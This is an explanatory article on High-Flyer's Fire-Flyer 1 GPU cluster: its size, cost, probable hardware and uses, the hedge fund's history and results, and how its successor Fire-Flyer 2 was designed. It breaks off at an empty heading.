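# Fire-Flyer 1, the GPU cluster High-Flyer built before DeepSeek

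## High-Flyer and its move to GPU computing

Fire-Flyer 1 (萤火一号) was a deep learning cluster built by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer (幻方). High-Flyer says the cluster had about 1,100 GPUs and cost about 200 million yuan. It was retired in 2021 after 18 months. Interest in it dates mostly from January 2025, when the AI models of DeepSeek, a company High-Flyer had founded in 2023, set off a fall of more than $1 trillion in US share values (Fortune, 2025). A claim spread that a hedge fund had built such a model as a side project for $6 million, but CyberScoop pointed out that this sum covered only a final training run and left out much larger earlier spending. People therefore began to ask what computing hardware High-Flyer already owned and when it had started buying it, and the fund's large-scale computing began with Fire-Flyer 1.

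### A fund run by programs

A hedge fund is a private investment fund for wealthy clients and institutions. In a speech on 30 August 2019, translated by Geopolitechs, High-Flyer's founder Liang Wenfeng said that a program decides what to buy and sell in a quantitative fund, so the portfolio manager is in effect a cluster of servers. He said plenty of traditional funds also use software to place their orders, while many quantitative funds place theirs by hand, and nearly all funds use statistics in research.

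Lu Zhengzhe, the fund's chief executive, described how High-Flyer trades in a June 2020 interview, available in English as Pekingnology's *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020*. High-Flyer feeds its models prices and trading volumes, economic data on the whole market, and "alternative" data from other sources that it has structured. The models predict how far each stock's price will move over a set period. A program uses these predictions to assemble a portfolio, and other programs carry out the trades. If the predictions are good, the portfolio beats the market index, and clients pay for this margin. Lu added that every trading strategy works for a limited time and that this time is getting shorter, so the fund depends on inventing and testing new strategies quickly. The business therefore has a continuing need for computing.

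Liang studied electronics and communication engineering at Zhejiang University and received a master's degree there in 2010. According to Lu, the founding team began experimenting with automated trading in 2008, as students. Liang opened a first investment firm, Jacobi, in 2013 and founded High-Flyer with several college friends in 2015, according to Fortune. Some accounts give 2016 instead, probably because the group has two regulated fund managers in mainland China. High-Flyer says on its investor page that one became regulated in 2015 and the other in 2016. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, found in Chinese corporate records that Liang held 55% of the firm and 99% of the votes.

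The fund grew fast enough to pay for expensive hardware. Lu put its assets at more than 20 billion yuan in 2020. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), an interview with Liang for the Chinese outlet Waves, put them at 100 billion in 2021. By January 2026 they had fallen to somewhat more than 70 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *High-Flyer posts 57% gain as China’s quant hedge funds outperform* (2026). Lu also said the firm was reinvesting about 70% of its yearly revenue in research and development.

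### From linear models to deep learning

Until the autumn of 2016, High-Flyer traded mainly on linear models and older kinds of machine learning. In a linear model of a stock, researchers have to choose "factors", such as last week's price change or a jump in trading volume, and the model gives each factor a weight and adds up the results. A neural network passes the data through many layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear operation between layers. It can find useful combinations of the data by itself, but this takes far more calculation.

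According to High-Flyer's history page, the firm first traded a live stock position from a deep-learning model on 21 October 2016, using GPUs for the calculation. Its earlier models had run mainly on CPUs, the general-purpose processors of ordinary computers. Lu spoke of earlier experiments, with tests on live data as early as 2015, and Liang told Yu that the firm had 100 GPU cards that year. Liang was recalling a round number eight years later, but his account is consistent with Lu's, and the fund seems to have had a fair number of GPUs about a year before it used them for live trading.

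The company says that by the end of 2017 it was using AI models in almost all of its strategies. Lu dated the full changeover to 2018, which is broadly consistent, since a few strategies could still have been left to convert. Liang explained the timing in the 2019 speech. Chinese quantitative funds had been competing to find the most factors, he said, and by 2017 it had become very hard to find a new one that worked. He said AI then gradually replaced the old multi-factor models across the industry, which would make High-Flyer's change part of a general shift. Lu claimed that High-Flyer stood out more, saying that almost no other quantitative investor in China had set up its own AI lab at the time. He was promoting his own fund, and he named no competitors for comparison.

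The success of its new models left High-Flyer short of computing power. The firm says on its history page that a single machine could no longer train its complex models, and that more and more training jobs were competing for limited equipment. Liang told Yu that the firm kept its GPUs in a commercial data centre until it had more than a few hundred, at which point the data centre could no longer meet its requirements and High-Flyer began to build its own server rooms.

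In 2019, High-Flyer registered a separate research company, High-Flyer AI (Hangzhou High-Flyer AI Fundamental Research Co., Ltd.), to work on AI algorithms and their basic applications. High-Flyer AI's hardware and software team developed Fire-Flyer 1. According to Fortune (2025), Liang's team began acquiring and developing Nvidia-based computing systems in 2019, well ahead of most Chinese firms.

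Four years later, in April 2023, High-Flyer announced that it would set up an independent group to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the American company OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The group took the name DeepSeek in May. *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual founding date of July 2023, when the group became a separate company. Liang told Yu that the new models had no direct connection with finance, hence the separate company. High-Flyer remained closely tied to DeepSeek, funding it and lending it some staff to fill gaps in the early team.

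### Why training needs many GPUs and a fast network

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but training a neural network also requires a vast number of multiplications and additions, which a GPU performs much faster than a CPU. High-Flyer also calls GPUs "accelerator cards" on its history page.

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, until its predictions fit the data. For example, four GPUs might each hold a copy of a toy model with a single weight of 0.50. Each GPU processes a quarter of the data and calculates a gradient, a number for how strongly and in which direction the weight should change. If the gradients are 0.2, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3, and each GPU subtracts a tenth of its own gradient from the weight, the copies move to 0.48, 0.46, 0.51 and 0.47 and no longer match.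 To keep them identical, the GPUs first add up their gradients, which gives 0.8, and divide by four to get an average of 0.2. Each GPU then subtracts a tenth of that average, so every copy has a weight of 0.48 before the next portion of data.

This way of splitting the work is called data parallelism. In a step called *allreduce*, the system sums the results from all GPUs and returns the sum to each one. This step repeats after every portion of data, and no GPU can finish updating its copy of the model until it receives the sum.

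The exchange takes negligible time for a model with one weight, but with 100 million weights of four bytes each, every GPU has 400 megabytes of gradients to combine with the others. If one GPU would need 6.4 seconds to process a portion of data, 64 GPUs sharing the work would finish in 0.1 seconds. But if the allreduce runs at 4 gigabytes per second, it takes another 0.1 seconds, so the 64 GPUs together are only 32 times as fast as one. Doubling the speed of the exchange would make the same 64 GPUs about 43 times as fast as one.

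The example is invented, but the speeds are realistic. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a DeepSeek engineering paper, reports speeds on the successor cluster, Fire-Flyer 2, of 1.6 to 4.8 gigabytes per second with Nvidia's standard communication software and 6.3 to 8.1 with DeepSeek's own. DeepSeek's software also halved the time taken to train an image-recognition model called VGG16. Part of the gain came from sending results while the GPUs were still calculating, which avoids some of the waiting that the example counts in full.

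How fast GPUs can exchange results depends on where they sit:

- A **node** is one server. In Fire-Flyer 2 each compute node holds eight GPUs.
- **PCIe** is the standard connection between a server's processor and its add-in cards. In the nodes that An and colleagues describe, a GPU can send the CPU a little over 27 gigabytes per second this way, though two GPUs that share a port get less than that each.
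- **NVLink** is Nvidia's direct link between GPUs. It is dearer than PCIe and much faster, at 600 gigabytes per second between a pair of cards in the same nodes.
- **InfiniBand** is a fast network for joining nodes. The version in Fire-Flyer 2 carries 200 gigabits per second, which is 25 gigabytes, and all eight GPUs of a node share one such connection.
- A **cluster** is a set of nodes on a network of this kind, able to work together on one job.

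Traffic is therefore tightest between the nodes, and a buyer who spends the whole budget on chips may end up with chips that wait.

The usual unit for the amount of computing is the GPU-hour, which is one GPU running for one hour. A cluster of 1,100 GPUs running nonstop would deliver 26,400 GPU-hours a day. High-Flyer reports 56.74 million GPU-hours for one year of Fire-Flyer 2, equivalent to about 6,500 GPUs running nonstop all year. The unit doesn't account for speed, so an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one.

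### Where the information comes from

Nearly everything published about Fire-Flyer 1 traces back to High-Flyer. The fullest record is the company's history page, which briefly gives the cluster's size, cost and length of service. High-Flyer also uses its clusters to sell its funds. On its page for investors, it says its clients include more than 10,000 wealthy individuals and advertises the "exceptionally powerful" performance of the Fire-Flyer platform. It therefore has little reason to publish failures or bottlenecks it never solved. Its dates and round sums are probably more reliable than its descriptions of performance.

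The interviews have the advantage that a journalist could ask questions. Lu's is especially useful because he gave it in June 2020, before anyone had heard of DeepSeek and could read later events back into the fund's plans. But he was explaining to an investment columnist why his fund was better than others, and he called its computing the most competitive in the industry. Liang spoke to Yu in May 2023, when he was hiring for DeepSeek and talking to possible funders, and he presented the computing power and the engineers as half of what the venture needed. Yu suggested that a quantitative fund might be stressing AI only to attract attention to its real business. Liang replied that the fund was no longer raising much money from the public. His reply answers the suspicion about the fund, but it hardly answers a similar suspicion about DeepSeek, which was looking for money.

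Engineering papers are harder to embellish, since other engineers know what the same chips and cables can do. An and colleagues, who include Liang, give part numbers, bandwidths and the bottlenecks they failed to remove. But they too are judging their own design, which they call cost-effective in the title. Their paper covers Fire-Flyer 2 and mentions Fire-Flyer 1 only in passing.

Outside reports add only limited independent evidence. Baptista's Reuters report took the figures for both clusters from the company's website and its posts on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, so it doesn't independently confirm them. An earlier profile of Liang in Fortune (2025), which followed the Financial Times, began its account of his chip purchases in 2021 and so omitted the first cluster. WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* traces DeepSeek to a High-Flyer research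 branch named Fire-Flyer and to years of stockpiling GPUs, but it draws on interviews Liang gave to others. DeepSeek did not answer the magazine's questions.

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, argued for tighter export controls, citing an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips. Chinese researchers and investors at a closed meeting that January had given a lower estimate, according to a summary that Schneider and colleagues translated. They dismissed a rumoured 50,000 chips and thought 10,000 A100s and perhaps 3,000 newer H800s more likely. Both counts include the 10,000 A100s associated with Fire-Flyer 2, and neither lists Fire-Flyer 1, which by then had been out of service for more than three years.

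## What the company's records say about size, cost and hardware

On its history page, High-Flyer lists 500 GPUs and a 200-gigabit-per-second network for Fire-Flyer 1 under 2019. For 2020, it reports a total investment of about 200 million yuan and 1,100 "accelerator cards", and says the cluster went into use that year to support AI research. For 2021, it says only that the cluster was retired after 18 months.

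Other events in the company's records confirm the years. High-Flyer lists the 500 GPUs with the registration of High-Flyer AI, which Yu also dates to 2019. It lists the 1,100 cards with its Hong Kong subsidiary's permit to bring foreign money into mainland Chinese shares, which came in 2020. It lists the retirement with the building of Fire-Flyer 2, which An and colleagues date to 2021.

### From 500 GPUs to 1,100

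The simplest explanation for the two counts is that High-Flyer built one cluster and then enlarged it. The company uses the same name in both years, and its wording for 2020 suggests that 1,100 was the total, including the first 500. It's also possible that the 500 GPUs were a trial system and the company then bought 1,100 new ones, for 1,600 in all. But High-Flyer was short of computing power at the time and had little reason to set aside the first GPUs, which were perhaps a year old.

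Liang's recollection doesn't quite match either count. He told Yu that the firm went from 100 cards in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019 and then to 10,000. Some of the 1,000 may have been older cards outside the cluster, since High-Flyer already had a few hundred GPUs before it built its own server rooms. Or the firm may have bought the cards for the enlargement late in 2019 and installed them the next year.

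More likely, Liang rounded the cluster's final size and gave the year in which the project began. Each number in his series is ten times the one before, so the figures are probably approximate. Yu's introduction to the interview is similarly loose with dates. It puts Fire-Flyer 2 two years after Fire-Flyer 1, which is correct only if Fire-Flyer 1 is dated to 2019. Liang's figure is therefore decent evidence of the cluster's size but poor evidence of when all of it was running.

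### Eighteen months of service

High-Flyer doesn't give the months in which the cluster started and stopped. If it entered use in 2020, ran for 18 months and was retired in 2021, it must have started by about the end of June 2020 and stopped no earlier than July 2021.

The company may instead have counted from the 500-GPU stage. The cluster would then have started in the second half of 2019 and stopped in the first half of 2021. The later dates fit High-Flyer's wording better, since the company says the cluster went into use in the year of the 1,100 cards. Baptista also says it entered operation in 2020, though he relied on the company's publications. The Chinese financial press was writing about Fire-Flyer 2 in January 2021, but companies often announce a new machine long before it replaces the old one.

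Running day and night for 18 months, 1,100 GPUs would have provided about 14.5 million GPU-hours (1,100 × 24 hours × about 548 days), the most the cluster could have supplied in its time in service. If it had only 500 GPUs for six of those months, the maximum was about 11.8 million.

Actual use must have been lower, because hardware fails and some GPUs sit idle between jobs. High-Flyer reports that Fire-Flyer 2 averaged at least 96% occupancy over one year. It gives no occupancy figure for Fire-Flyer 1, but a team running its first large cluster is unlikely to have done better.

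High-Flyer says that in the same year it gave 15.33 million GPU-hours of Fire-Flyer 2's idle time to research support. That is more than Fire-Flyer 1 could have delivered in its entire time in service.

### What the money bought

Dividing 200 million yuan by 1,100 gives about 182,000 yuan per GPU. At the average exchange rate for 2020, roughly 6.9 yuan to the dollar, that is about $26,000 per GPU and $29 million for the whole cluster.

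This is well above the price of the GPU alone. A "total investment" presumably includes the servers, network and storage, and may include the server room, but High-Flyer doesn't break the sum down. The same crude division gives about 100,000 yuan per GPU for Fire-Flyer 2, so the first cluster cost nearly twice as much per GPU. Part of the difference is probably due to scale, since a server room costs more per GPU when it holds fewer of them, and a buyer can bargain harder for 10,000 cards than for 1,100.

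High-Flyer may also have bought more expensive servers for Fire-Flyer 1. An and colleagues put the price of a Fire-Flyer 2 node at 60% of the price of the DGX-A100, Nvidia's ready-made server with eight A100s. Without that saving, Fire-Flyer 2 would have cost about 167,000 yuan per GPU, close to the figure for Fire-Flyer 1. They also write that experience with Fire-Flyer 1 helped them decide on the cheaper PCIe cards. This is consistent with the first cluster having used the more expensive kind of server, but an expensive server room would produce the same total.

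The price comparison for Fire-Flyer 2 also gives a rough idea of what Fire-Flyer 1's network might have cost. The network makes up about 3% of the combined price of servers and network in Fire-Flyer 2, and about 17% in a cluster of the same size built from DGX servers. The same shares of Fire-Flyer 1's 200 million yuan would be between 6 and 35 million, or less if some of the money went on a building. The lower end is more plausible, because the 17% is for a network with three layers of switches connecting 10,000 GPUs, and 1,100 GPUs can use a simpler one.

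Liang told Yu that electricity and maintenance cost High-Flyer only about 1% of the price of its computing hardware each year. At that rate, Fire-Flyer 1 would have cost at most 2 million yuan a year to run.

The power use of Fire-Flyer 2 allows a rough check of Liang's 1% figure. An and colleagues give 2,500 watts for a node of eight GPUs. At that rate, 1,100 GPUs would use about 3 million kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about 2 million yuan at an assumed price of 0.65 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The servers' electricity alone would use up Liang's 1%, leaving nothing for cooling or repairs, so his figure looks a bit low for this cluster but is the right order of magnitude.

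The bigger cost was the hardware's loss in value, and 18 months is a short life for a cluster. An and colleagues estimate that renting cloud computing for around two years can cost as much as buying a whole cluster. By that rule of thumb, a company that stopped using its cluster after 18 months would have done better to rent, unless it could sell or reuse the hardware.

When Yu suggested that GPUs usually lose 20% of their value each year, Liang replied that he hadn't calculated it exactly but that it shouldn't be so much, and that High-Flyer had sold retired cards second-hand at good prices. He didn't say which cards these were, but some may well have come from Fire-Flyer 1, the only cluster the firm is known to have retired by then.

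Even if the hardware lost 20% of its original price each year, its resale value would fall by 30% over 18 months, or 60 million yuan if High-Flyer had spent all 200 million on hardware it could resell. Resale would not recover any money spent on installation or a server room, although High-Flyer could have reused the room.

### The GPU model

High-Flyer doesn't name the GPU manufacturer or model on its history page. Fortune's account of Nvidia-based systems from 2019 onwards makes Nvidia very likely. Baptista reports that both clusters consisted entirely of Nvidia A100s.

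This is probably wrong for Fire-Flyer 1. The A100 was new in May 2020, when NVIDIA (2020) published the data sheet for its DGX A100 server, so the 500 GPUs of 2019 must have been something else. If those 500 were still in the cluster when it reached 1,100 GPUs, at most 600 could have been A100s.

A complete replacement would have been difficult in the time available. The A100 was released in May 2020, and a cluster of 1,100 of them would have had to start by about the end of June to run for 18 months and still retire in 2021. High-Flyer would have needed to obtain and install more than a thousand of the new cards within weeks of their release. It may have rounded the 18 months, which would allow slightly more time.

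Yu also dated High-Flyer's first A100s to 2021, in asking Liang why the firm was among the first in the Asia-Pacific region to get them. He didn't correct the date, and said the firm had begun testing and planning for the new card very early. It would also be odd to retire 1,100 A100s in the same year as building a cluster of about 10,000 of them, unless "retired" meant that High-Flyer moved the cards into the new cluster. Baptista seems to have attributed the second cluster's hardware to the first, though this is only a tentative reading.

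The GPU model used in Fire-Flyer 1 is unknown. The V100, the A100's predecessor in Nvidia's data-centre range, was already on sale in 2017 and is the obvious candidate, but no source connects it with the cluster. High-Flyer could also have bought cheaper cards or a mixture.

The cluster's computing power is hard to estimate from the count of 1,100 cards without knowing which model they were. NVIDIA (2017) advertised that eight V100s could train ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, in 7.4 hours, compared with 18 hours for eight of the earlier P100s and 44 for eight of the even older K80s. A cluster of 1,100 cards could therefore be about six times as fast with one model as with another. NVIDIA later claimed that the DGX A100 trained the language model BERT six times as fast as a system with eight V100s. Manufacturers pick tests that suit the new product, so the usual gap was probably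 smaller, but a V100 still did much less work in an hour than an A100.

The GPU model also affects estimates of how many restricted chips DeepSeek could use. The United States banned exports of the A100 to China in September 2022. If Baptista were right, High-Flyer might have bought about 1,100 A100s in addition to the 10,000 in Fire-Flyer 2. If the first cluster used older GPUs, they would not count toward that total.

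### Nodes, network, storage and location

High-Flyer gives the network's speed as 200 gigabits per second, which could mean several things because a network has many connections. It uses the same expression for Fire-Flyer 2, where An and colleagues describe one InfiniBand card of that speed in each node. Fire-Flyer 1 probably had the same kind of connection. An and colleagues chose InfiniBand for the second cluster partly because RoCE, a competing fast form of Ethernet, was less mature then than it later became, and it would have been no more mature in 2019.

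High-Flyer gives the speed only for the 500-GPU stage. It presumably kept the same speed when it added the other 600, because in an allreduce all the GPUs wait for the slowest connection.

It is unclear how many GPUs shared each connection. The reported totals, 500 GPUs in the first stage and 1,100 in the full cluster, divide evenly into nodes of four (125 and 275 nodes) but not into nodes of eight, as in Fire-Flyer 2 (62.5 and 137.5). Four therefore seems the better fit, unless High-Flyer left a few GPUs out to get round numbers, as it may have done, in which case eight fits equally well.

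If eight GPUs in a node share a connection of 200 gigabits per second, each gets an average of about 3 gigabytes per second when all are sending at once. With four GPUs to a node, each gets about 6, which would shorten the wait in every allreduce.

The one clue about Fire-Flyer 1's storage comes from Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek brings disruption to AI-optimized parallel file systems*, which reports that DeepSeek has used its file system 3FS in its clusters since at least 2019. A parallel file system spreads data over many storage servers so that many nodes can read it at the same time. DeepSeek didn't exist in 2019, so the first users must have been at High-Flyer, which was building Fire-Flyer 1 that year. An early version of 3FS may therefore have run on it. Tom's Hardware also quotes a read speed of 7.3 terabytes per second, but this is DeepSeek's figure for its own clusters and doesn't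 show how fast the storage was in 2019 or how much data it held.

There are no known measurements of how fast Fire-Flyer 1 ran calculations or allreduce. Even knowing the correct GPU model would give only a theoretical maximum, because the actual speed would depend on how well High-Flyer's software kept the GPUs busy.

The location is uncertain too. High-Flyer's main office is in Hangzhou, but a server room can be anywhere with enough power and a good data connection. Fire-Flyer 1 had 500 GPUs in its first stage, so it was probably big enough for one of the firm's own server rooms, but Liang didn't tell Yu where these were.

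## What the cluster was used for

On its history page, High-Flyer says it needed large-scale computing because its trading models had outgrown single machines. But Liang, the firm's founder, told Yu in 2023 that trading alone would have needed only a few cards, and that the main motive was curiosity.

### The case for trading

The best evidence that Fire-Flyer 1 served the fund comes from two accounts from the time. On 31 May 2020, Bloomberg's *Billions Going to China’s Quants Takes Fight to Global Funds* reported that High-Flyer had its own supercomputer and a team of 60 engineers and data scientists. Ten days later, in the interview that Pekingnology translated, Lu explained what the computer was for. Neither account uses the name Fire-Flyer 1, but High-Flyer had no other known large cluster then.

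Lu said general-purpose computers had been enough while the fund's models were simple. The cluster let the firm train models with far more weights, and the firm began testing new trading strategies on it soon after building it. Lu also expected the cluster to process live market information faster, so the fund could eventually trade more often. He didn't mention any work outside investing, but he was answering an investment columnist's questions.

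He said the firm had spent nearly 200 million yuan on computing over the previous three years, including more than 100 million on hardware. The total is so close to High-Flyer's figure for Fire-Flyer 1 that both may refer to the same spending. If so, a good part of it went to software and other costs, and the equipment cost less than 182,000 yuan per GPU.

A small improvement in the fund's predictions would have been enough to pay for the cluster. Lu said a single stock-selection model could support nearly all of High-Flyer's products, so a better model would help nearly all of its clients. With 20 billion yuan under management, one extra percentage point of return is worth 200 million yuan a year, as much as the cluster cost. At an assumed performance fee of 20%, High-Flyer would keep 40 million of that and its clients would get the rest. By September 2021 High-Flyer managed about 90 billion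 yuan, and the same extra point would have earned it 180 million a year.

Competition gave the firm another reason to buy computers. In the August 2019 speech translated by Geopolitechs, Liang said that funds saw their rivals' results every week and that clients called immediately if a fund fell behind. He expected the next improvements to come from combining strategies. A fund with 4 billion yuan might split it equally among four models, but it would then earn only the average of their returns. Liang wanted to combine the models so that all four worked with the whole 4 billion. He warned that every model needs its own team. Each model also needs its own training runs, so this plan would have increased demand for GPUs.

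At least one competitor, the large Chinese quantitative fund Ubiquant (九坤), made a similar investment. It turned to AI after 2018 and built an AI lab and a computing cluster between 2019 and early 2020, according to China Securities Journal (2022). A fund could evidently want such a machine for ordinary business reasons, and High-Flyer was less unusual than Lu had claimed.

### Liang's account of curiosity

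Yu asked Liang whether the fund had built its cluster to predict prices. Liang replied that the fund had done a lot of research outside investing, and compared buying the cluster to buying a piano for a family that can afford one and has people eager to play it. He said that researchers who finish a small experiment always want to run a larger one, and that the firm had come to install as much computing power as it could.

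His later decisions make this more believable, since a founder who cared only about better trades had little reason to make them. He founded DeepSeek to do research, and told Yu he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for it. In *开始使用 hfai* (2022), a guide to its training platform, High-Flyer also invited outsiders to apply for time on Fire-Flyer 2.

Minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors leaked in July 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said that DeepSeek's researchers can spend about half their time on projects they choose themselves, as long as computing power is available. This is much like the open-ended research he had described to Yu. But all of these examples date from after Fire-Flyer 1 was retired, and Liang may have become more ambitious as the fund grew richer.

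Liang probably wasn't thinking mainly of Fire-Flyer 1 when he answered Yu, either. Yu had begun this part of the interview by asking why the firm had stockpiled 10,000 GPUs, and Liang had just mentioned building Fire-Flyer 2. His claim that trading needed far fewer cards is easier to believe for 10,000 GPUs than for Fire-Flyer 1's 1,100.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

Taken literally, "a few cards" conflicts with High-Flyer's statement that a single machine had become inadequate. A training server often holds eight GPUs, so a few would fit in one machine. By Liang's own count, the firm already had far more than a few cards in 2015.

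But he may have meant the cards a fund needs to run its finished models. A trained model needs fairly little calculation to make a prediction, while the search for a better model can use almost any amount. Suppose training one candidate model takes eight GPUs a day. A fund with one eight-GPU server can test one candidate a day, while a cluster of 1,100 GPUs can test 137 a day, which would take the single server four and a half months. The fund could trade with either, but it would find improvements much sooner with the cluster.

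High-Flyer's statement that Fire-Flyer 1 supported "AI research" is also ambiguous, because the research could have been on trading models or on something else entirely. Liang's examples of research outside investing were mostly about finance. He wanted to know what kind of model could describe the whole financial market, whether a more concise description existed, and whether the same methods would work in other fields. A fund could trade on a good answer to the first question, so the same project might count as basic research to Liang and as strategy development to Lu.

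Lu had funds to promote and Liang had a new company, but Lu spoke while the cluster was new, so his account deserves somewhat more weight for Fire-Flyer 1. He even conceded that the investment didn't immediately show in the value of the funds, although this was also convenient for him, since it meant clients couldn't check his claims against their returns.

High-Flyer has not published even a partial breakdown of the jobs run on Fire-Flyer 1, so it is unclear how much of the cluster's time went to trading. It has published a partial breakdown for Fire-Flyer 2.

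No known model, research paper or outside user is tied to Fire-Flyer 1 by name either, though a paper that mentions the cluster only in a line about equipment would be easy to miss. The absence of known trading models means little, since a fund keeps them secret. Research outside investing is more often published, and High-Flyer's engineers wrote openly about their work on Fire-Flyer 2, so a large programme of such research on Fire-Flyer 1 would probably have become known. Trading was therefore probably the cluster's main use, with an unknown amount of broader research alongside it.

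### Was it an early bet on language models?

The headline of *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) describes DeepSeek as having begun as a hobby, while Yu credited High-Flyer with foresight for stockpiling GPUs in 2021. DeepSeek's success can also make the earlier Fire-Flyer 1 look like an early bet on large language models, the text-predicting models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

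High-Flyer can't have started the project because of GPT-3, the language model that showed how much could be gained from size. It installed its first 500 GPUs in 2019, and OpenAI didn't publish the GPT-3 paper until 28 May 2020. Bloomberg reported that High-Flyer's supercomputer existed three days after the paper came out. High-Flyer might have ordered some of the last cards after reading the paper.

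Liang told Yu that GPT-3 had made it clear that a lot of computing power was needed, then immediately discussed the decision to build Fire-Flyer 2 in 2021. For the earlier years, he cited AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose low error rate in 2012 had revived interest in neural networks.

GPT-3 had predecessors, so a well-informed engineer could have bet on language models in 2019. But Liang didn't mention language models in his speech that August, and neither did Lu in June 2020. Both were addressing investors, so their silence is only weak evidence that the fund wasn't betting on them. The fund may also have trained small language models to extract trading signals from news, since it was already using "alternative" data, but there is no source for this.

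By December 2022, after Fire-Flyer 1's retirement, High-Flyer was working with language models. *haiscale* (小杞, 2022), a post on the company's technical blog, compared High-Flyer's software for training on many GPUs with the standard tools in PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library. The test model was GPT-2 Medium, a smaller relative of GPT-3. According to Liang, hiring for what became DeepSeek began around the same time, when ChatGPT became popular.

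Liang's round numbers for the firm's GPUs also suggest that Fire-Flyer 2 is more likely to have been the bet, though he described the growth as gradual. On average, the number of cards grew about 78% a year between 2015 and 2019, from 100 to 1,000, then more than tripled each year to reach 10,000 in 2021. Fire-Flyer 1 belongs to the slower period, and the acceleration came after GPT-3.

GPT-3 may have prompted the acceleration, but High-Flyer could also have bought more GPUs because it had more money. The fund's assets more than quadrupled between mid-2020 and September 2021.

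### The fund's results

Most of High-Flyer's best published returns came before the cluster was in full service. Bloomberg reported that its funds benchmarked to the CSI 500, an index of smaller Chinese companies, gained 60% in 2019. A small fund that used only machine learning gained 99% that year and another 23% in the first months of 2020. The best fund at a rival, Inno Asset Management, returned 128% in 2019. Lu said machine learning had raised High-Flyer's returns by 20%, but he meant the method in general, which the firm had used for years.

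In a 2020 brochure, High-Flyer said its flagship product had beaten the CSI 500 by a combined 120 percentage points over the previous three years, according to the technology news site TechCentral. Much of that period came before the cluster. Such results attracted money, and the firm grew quickly.

High-Flyer's returns then fell sharply. Shen and Li (2022), in *China's quant funds become victims of their own success*, reported that one High-Flyer fund, designed to beat the CSI 500, gained 21.9% in the first nine months of 2021 and lost 13.1% in the last three, while the index rose 3.6%. The fund gained about 6% over the full year. Another fund, which hedged to reduce its market exposure, lost 12.1% in the last quarter and 8.1% over the year.

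High-Flyer's funds lost more than 11% on average that quarter, the worst result among the 28 largest Chinese quantitative managers, according to Hedgeweek. Only seven of the 28 made money. Some products of High-Flyer and other leading firms fell more than 20% from their peaks, according to the China Securities Journal article *大胆创新还是“病急乱投医”* (王, 2023).

On 28 December 2021, High-Flyer apologized to investors on WeChat, saying "We feel deeply guilty." According to Bloomberg, the firm said that its AI had picked reasonable stocks for the long term but timed its trades badly. The models also tended to take more risk when the market swung widely, which deepened the losses. High-Flyer added that quantitative funds had grown too fast and were making similar trades. It had already stopped accepting new money in November, and in March 2022 its marketing head advised some clients who were sensitive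 to volatility to withdraw theirs.

These figures can't show what Fire-Flyer 1 contributed. High-Flyer retired the cluster at some point in 2021, possibly before the worst quarter. The fund had also become several times larger. If a model correctly predicts that a share will rise by 1%, a small fund can earn nearly all of that, but a large fund may push the price up by 0.6% with its own orders and earn much less. Analysts at China Merchants Securities found that quantitative funds with more assets tended to beat the market by less, Bloomberg reported.

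Good returns would be just as hard to interpret, because High-Flyer was also hiring deep-learning scientists, adding data and changing its strategies during the same years, and any of these could have improved its predictions. To isolate the cluster's effect, the firm would have to compare models trained with and without it on the same stocks over the same days, and subtract the same trading costs from both. High-Flyer may well have made such comparisons when it tested new strategies, but it hasn't published any.

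## What engineering papers show about Fire-Flyer 2 and DeepSeek

An and colleagues mention Fire-Flyer 1 in only one sentence, where they say that experiments on it helped them choose PCIe A100s, the version of the A100 that plugs into an ordinary server, for Fire-Flyer 2. They don't describe the experiments, but they do explain why the cheaper cards were good enough.

### Why cheaper cards were enough

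Most popular models were still small when the team designed Fire-Flyer 2. The paper's examples, such as ResNet and BERT, all have fewer than a billion weights. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, for the weight itself, its gradient and some running averages. A model with a billion weights would need about 16 gigabytes, plus working space, and each GPU in Fire-Flyer 2 has 40 gigabytes. Each GPU could hold a whole model, so the GPUs had little to exchange except gradients.

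The team found that a single 200-gigabit network card could carry both the gradients and the training data of eight GPUs in its own training jobs. High-Flyer reports the same network speed for Fire-Flyer 1, so the experiments may have included measuring how much of that speed real jobs used. This is a guess, but it would have been natural to check before ordering more than a thousand servers.

### The comparison with Nvidia's server

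Nvidia's DGX-A100 server links all eight GPUs directly and has nine network cards. An and colleagues compare the two designs for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. They give only relative prices.

| | Fire-Flyer 2 | DGX-A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second per GPU (16-bit matrix multiplication) | 220 | 263 |
| Network cards per node | 1 | 9 |
| Power per node (watts) | 2,500 | 4,200 |
| Price per node | 60 | 100 |
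| Switches in the cluster | 122 | 1,320 |
| Price of all servers | 11,250 | 19,000 |
| Price of the network | 350 | 4,000 |
| Total price | 11,600 | 23,000 |

A Fire-Flyer 2 node has about 83% of the speed of a DGX node at 60% of the price, or 1.38 times as much calculation for the same money. The saving on the whole cluster is larger, about half, because the price of the network falls by a greater proportion than that of the servers. A DGX cluster needs a network connection for each of its 10,000 GPUs, while Fire-Flyer 2 needs one for each of its about 1,250 nodes.

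The team also divided the cluster into two zones of about 600 GPU nodes each. Each zone has its own two-layer network of switches with 800 ports, and the storage servers connect to both zones. Only a few cables join the zones directly, so the scheduling software lets at most one job at a time run across both. A third layer of switches would have removed this restriction but raised the price of the network from 350 to 600. The increase is only about 2% of the total price, so most of the saving came from the cheaper servers and having one connection per node.

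The comparison slightly favors Fire-Flyer 2. The 83% figure measures matrix multiplication, the main calculation in training, which happens inside one GPU, so it leaves out any time GPUs spend waiting for each other. A node with one network card should lose more time this way than a node with nine. Part of the saving therefore comes from buying less bandwidth, which is worthwhile only if the jobs don't need it.

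### How HFReduce works

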